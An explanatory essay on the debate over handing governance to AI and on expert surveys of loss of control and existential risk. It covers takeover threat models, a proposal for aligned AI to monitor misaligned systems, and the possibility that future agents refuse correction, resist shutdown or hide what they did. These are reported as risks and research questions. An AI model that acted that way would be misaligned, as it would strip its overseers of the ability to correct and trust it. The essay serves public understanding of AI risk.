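Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she published her essay on 11 November 2026. She describes a man at a large AI company who told her that he didn't prefer permanent rule by an AI, but saw no other outcome once superintelligence existed. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, repeats her estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, with higher support inside the companies. Her figures are a newcomer's impressions, not survey results. Dean Ball of OpenAI also says the view is extremely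 common in AI safety circles, but that the people who hold it don't always think it's good. Some of the people Teslo met may similarly expect AI rule without wanting it.

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving. In the post, which TheWrap quotes at length, he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that was a thousand times more capable than them in every field, or of AI that improved itself without limits. But he rejected a handover and wanted AI to give everyone more agency. He can avoid a handover and get that agency only if developers don't build the systems he describes. Wang called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable, and he said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wants AI companies to use most of their computing power to serve customers rather than to let AI improve itself.

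His post led to new demands for legislation. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026).

Three days after Wang's post, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees believed humans would and should safely hand authority to AI. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* adds that the company disputed this. Amodei answered the same day in a post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints in full. He wrote that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea" and that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI. He distinguished this from letting AI do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, about which he has mixed views. He also accused some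 rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products.

Critics compared Amodei's denial with his earlier remarks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* recalls that in February he wanted to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, which fits his distinction between doing tasks and governing. The article also quotes a prediction from late 2024 that AI systems would be the leaders and give orders to humans. That fits less well, though predicting something doesn't mean wanting it. Williams thinks support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with everything else Amodei has said publicly.

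Whether anyone has a way to keep people in charge matters more than Amodei's sincerity, and Mowshowitz thinks nobody does. As far as he can tell, every alternative to handover is worse or unstable, except not building superintelligence. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, hopes people could use aligned AI to monitor other systems and keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. But he expects this to fail on the current path, and Mowshowitz points out that it would require a cap on the speed of progress that Barak doesn't know how to set. Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September. Amodei says letting Claude build one frontier model after another without meaningful supervision would be unsafe, but he hasn't said how much automation is too much.

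### Self-government and competence

Amodei's main argument against AI rule is that autocrats and their admirers have always made the same promise of better and faster decisions than democracy can deliver. Even if the promise were true, he argues, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. Alexander replies that a liberal state exists to provide services such as public order, so if people would accept robot dustmen who did the job better, they should accept robot legislators too. He suspects that discomfort with AI rule comes from a nationalist wish to see one's own kind in charge.

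But liberals have also valued self-government. In 1861, John Stuart Mill argued that even a perfectly good despot's subjects would become passive, because they would have no reason to think about public affairs. A town can also dismiss its dustmen. If it couldn't, and they controlled the police too, it would be odd to keep calling them service providers.

*Co získáme a o co přijdeme, když se dobrovolně vzdáme kontroly*, an article in the Czech weekly Respekt, describes a thought experiment in which Americans can press a red button that would make China so powerful that they could barely follow what it was doing. Americans would also become richer than ever, with new medicines and no need to work, but they could never take the decision back. Many people would refuse, even if they trusted China's present government, because they couldn't know what a later one would do.

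How much permanence counts against a handover depends on how much would be lost by waiting. If good AI rule would last 10,000 years, spending a century testing the candidate would use up 1% of that time. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of installing a bad ruler by more than about one percentage point. But if human government carried a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, the risk over that century would be nearly 10%, and the tests would have to reduce the chance of a bad ruler by roughly ten points to justify the delay. Alexander thinks that if politics kept getting worse at its recent rate, another fifty years would probably end in dictatorship, civil war or annihilation.

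Human control can also make mistakes permanent. An AI guardian built in 1800 to uphold its makers' morals might have protected slavery. An essay from the research organisation Forethought therefore argues that if people hand over control at all, it should be to AIs that think carefully about ethics and act on their conclusions, even when those conclusions differ greatly from current practice. But people would have trouble telling a moral discovery from a moral error. Forethought's podcast raises the question of whether people could recognise an AI that was better at philosophy than they are.

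The podcast also discusses the argument that majority rule might put digital minds in charge if they deserved political rights and came to outnumber humans. But software can be copied, so a party could win elections by making more voters. Any fair system would need rules about who may create digital minds, and people would have to agree on those rules before being outvoted.

A handover would also need somebody's permission. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that a democratic process would first ask whether to build such AI at all, a decision the companies have already made. Anthropic once consulted about 1,000 Americans on the principles for Claude, but it decided what to do with their answers. Amodei told CBS in September that he would accept some kind of joint oversight by democratic governments, though he expected this to take years.

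Polls suggest that voters would not agree to hand over control to AI now. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half of the voters in one survey said AI was moving too fast. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of American voters in another survey opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Neither result is specifically about handover. The polling firm Blue Rose Research came closer when it asked just over 2,000 Americans about possible futures with AI. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) concludes from their answers that they don't find Silicon Valley's utopias attractive. People might change their minds if AI began curing their relatives, but even a large majority would be deciding for descendants who could never reverse the vote.

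A perfectly trustworthy AI might well govern better than most politicians. Alexander's strongest examples assume such an AI, but people would have to identify it with the same imperfect tests they use now. Handover makes sense only to someone who thinks that developers can give AI the right goals, which Yudkowsky and Soares do not believe, and that people still couldn't or shouldn't keep the power to overrule the AI. Developers would also have to get more right than they would under human control, because nobody could correct their mistakes afterwards.

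## How likely do experts think loss of control is, and why do they disagree?

Experts disagree widely about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, which researchers half-jokingly call "P(doom)". Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, and LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Surveys give a better idea of what less famous researchers think, but nearly all their questions are about extinction or mass death, so they measure only indirectly how likely experts think a loss of control is.

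### The AI Impacts surveys

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, and Grace has led all four since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the results of the third. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues took this survey, and participants received one of three versions of a question about extinction. The first version asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asked how likely human "inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause the same outcome. The third asked how likely future AI advances were to cause it within the next 100 years.

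The median answer was 5% for the first question and 10% for the second. But the second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could destroy or disempower humanity. Different people answered each question, but the most likely explanation for the discrepancy is that naming a cause makes an outcome easier to imagine. Similarly, people tend to think death from heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause is more likely than death from natural causes.

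AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth survey in December 2024, before the attack on Hugging Face, but didn't publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial site, reports that the analysis covered 1,580 researchers. The median answer to the first question had doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean had risen much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. The mean is probably the better guide, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a modest change of opinion can therefore double the median. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

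Wording had an even larger effect on the dates researchers expected. As a group, they gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. But when asked about automating every occupation, they gave a date of 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Given the 56-year gap, the researchers probably don't have a settled forecast, and the same may be true of their estimates of extinction.

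Researchers can also give extinction a 10% chance without thinking about it much. In the fourth survey, 83% of researchers said that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main worry in answer to an open-ended question.

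### Forecasts of deaths

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI is to cause mass death. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* counts an event as a catastrophe if it kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe by 2100 if it was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10% chance if by 2030 it could match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

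The second scenario, in which AI has matched or overtaken people, is close to the one that matters for human control. The AI Impacts questions don't specify how capable AI becomes. Someone who gives a 10% chance of disaster, but thinks there is only a 50% chance that AI will ever surpass people, may think the risk is nearly 20% if it does.

Other groups have asked about smaller disasters. The institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative asked more than 270 experts about the next five years. They gave a 10% chance that, without more safeguards, AI would kill over a million people or cause more than $100 billion in losses.

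| Who answered | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, caused by inability to control AI | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 10% |
| Forecasting panel, 2026 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100, after slow progress to 2030 | 2% |
| Forecasting panel, 2026 | The same, after rapid progress | 10% |
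| MIT's experts | Over a million deaths or $100 billion lost within five years | 10% |

The 10% figure turns up oddly often for such different events. Differing time limits explain some of this, but many people probably use 10% to mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about". The psychologist Julian Kauk put the first AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median answer of 10%. Loss of control was the most likely cause according to 88% of the answers. These results are little evidence about the risk itself, because the models' training data includes the surveys. 18% of their explanations referred to polls, experts or forecasters.

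### Extinction and loss of control are different events

Few surveys ask about losing control itself. In a YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults in October 2025, 63% thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Only 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, so at least a tenth must think people could lose control and survive. The respondents were members of the public, and the results don't include the probability they assigned to either event.

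The most relevant recent survey of researchers is small. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 of them whether self-improving AI could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found this very plausible and 33.3% somewhat plausible. But a "major risk" could include many things besides loss of control, and nearly half of the researchers also expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

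Paul Christiano has separated these events more carefully than any of the surveys. In *My views on "doom"*, a 2023 post, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that a takeover would happen and kill most people at 11%. He thus expected most people to survive about half of all takeovers. He added 9% for most people dying in other ways around the time powerful AI arrives, such as in a more destructive war:

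0.22 × 0.5 + 0.09 = 0.20

So he gave almost the same probability to most people dying as to a takeover, but takeover accounted for only about half of the probability of most people dying. He estimated a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI. A newspaper could report any of these numbers as his P(doom). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible and catastrophic loss of control very soon. He gave no probability in that warning.

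Some well-known objections to the extinction forecasts therefore don't count against a loss of control. Eric Xing, who teaches machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University and has a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI could wipe people out with a virus. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he compares making a virus to building with Lego without instructions, where the structure collapses if one piece is out of place. That is a good reason to lower an estimate of the chance of extinction, but an AI that couldn't make a virus might still be impossible to switch off.

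An extinction estimate can also overstate the chance of losing control, because people could use an AI they still control to kill one another. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) points out that losing control of some systems need not be a disaster. Carlsmith's estimate is easier to interpret because he asked specifically about permanent disempowerment by AI, though he left out cases where people choose to hand over control.

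### Who chooses to answer

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2023 replied, and about 10% replied to its fourth survey. If those who replied differ from those who didn't, the results could be badly wrong. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the fourth survey. About 4% of those invited gave at least a 10% chance of disaster, and about another 4% gave a lower chance. Without some assumption about how the rest would have answered, the share of all those invited who would have given at least a 10% chance could be anywhere from 4% to 96%.

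The real error is probably much smaller. People ignore surveys mostly because they are busy, and Grace and colleagues tried to reveal little about the questions before researchers agreed to take part, so worried researchers had no special reason to accept. But the fourth survey probably includes too few staff from the leading AI companies, because they publish less at academic venues than they used to.

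Selection matters far more when people know the topic in advance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people attending a Harvard event on AI risk. Their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' median in 2023. Most attendees weren't AI researchers, and the question differed slightly, but people who choose to spend an evening on AI risk are likely to be worried about it already.

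Interviews with employees have the same problem. Palisade Research recorded interviews with 22 current and former staff of AI companies, and had released 12 of them when SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* described the project. Geoffrey Irving, who proposed debate as a way to oversee AI, puts the chance of extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda puts it at 10% or more. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and says safety researchers are over-represented. These people know the systems well, so their reasons deserve attention, but their average shouldn't be treated as the opinion of the industry.

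Critics of AI Impacts object to the questions as well as the sample. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea. The difference between the first two questions in 2023 suggests that wording can push answers up. But wording is unlikely to explain why people who read the same question disagreed so widely. When Kauk reanalysed the 2023 data, he found that the middle 90% of answers to a single question ran from 0% to 70%.

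### Tools, agents and doctrines

To find out why experts disagree, Severin Field surveyed 111 of them about their reactions to common AI safety arguments. They fell into two clusters, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with safety concepts like this one.

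Field concludes that teaching researchers the basic concepts would improve the debate. It might, but his result doesn't prove that unfamiliarity with those concepts makes people less worried. People who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so the worry may come first. People can also understand an argument without accepting it. Thorstad and Gallow know instrumental convergence better than most people who fear it, and neither thinks it shows much.

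*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts experts by what they expect to happen. Under the dominance doctrine, whoever builds superintelligence first keeps control of it and can overpower everyone else. Under the extinction doctrine, nobody keeps control, and humanity dies out or is permanently disempowered. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work but doesn't overturn the economy or the balance of power between states.

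Two of the four authors work for ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and the other two work for the AI company Conjecture. They collected published statements and did not survey anyone, so they can't say how many experts hold each view. They point out that the first two camps both think superintelligence is coming soon and that people could not control a superintelligence with the wrong goals. The two camps disagree about whether researchers will learn to give it the right goals in time.

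But some of the most interesting positions don't fit the scheme well. Hanson expects people to lose much of their influence and live comfortably on their investments, which is neither extinction nor business as usual. Someone who hopes for a handover to a trustworthy AI expects humans to give up control and welcomes this. Amadori and colleagues accept that many experts hedge between the doctrines, and they named one camp "extinction" even though it includes futures in which people survive.

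The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to need attention given how severe the consequences could be. It doesn't label these groups or average their estimates. Experts can disagree about any of the report's three conditions for a loss of control: the AI's capability, inclination and opportunity.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

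Experts disagree about how fast AI will improve, and this affects their estimates. The forecasting panel gave a risk five times as high after rapid progress as after slow progress. But that difference is far too small to explain the gap between LeCun and Yampolskiy. If experts disagreed only about pace, and the panel's medians were about right, their estimates of such a catastrophe would mostly fall between 2% and 10%.

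Experts also disagree about how general AI will become. Since Field's survey, companies have moved towards agents, so fewer of the leading systems fit the picture of AI as a mere tool, though this doesn't make the agents uncontrollable. The larger disagreement is over how training shapes goals. Of two people who agree that superintelligent agents will exist in ten years, one may expect training to make the agents accept correction, as it mostly has so far, while the other expects this to fail once they are strong enough to refuse.

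Evidence could in principle settle these questions. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute complains, in the Scripps News article, that predictions of extinction can't be proved or disproved. She is largely right about extinction itself, since nobody would be left to confirm the prediction, but less so about the steps leading to it. Researchers can test whether models resist shutdown when their instructions are clear, or whether better training stops agents from hiding what they did.

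Experts could give different estimates only because they disagree about what counts as control, and no experiment could settle that. Two experts might both see a 5% chance that AI seizes power by force and a 40% chance that people end up healthy and rich in a world run by AI institutions they can no longer overrule. Asked how likely permanent and severe disempowerment is, the first answers 45% because she counts both futures. The second answers 5% because he thinks people who have everything they want haven't been severely disempowered. They would look like a pessimist and an optimist, though they agree on how likely each future is. A survey could separate their forecasts from their definitions by describing each future in detail, asking how likely it is, and only then asking whether the people in it are in control.
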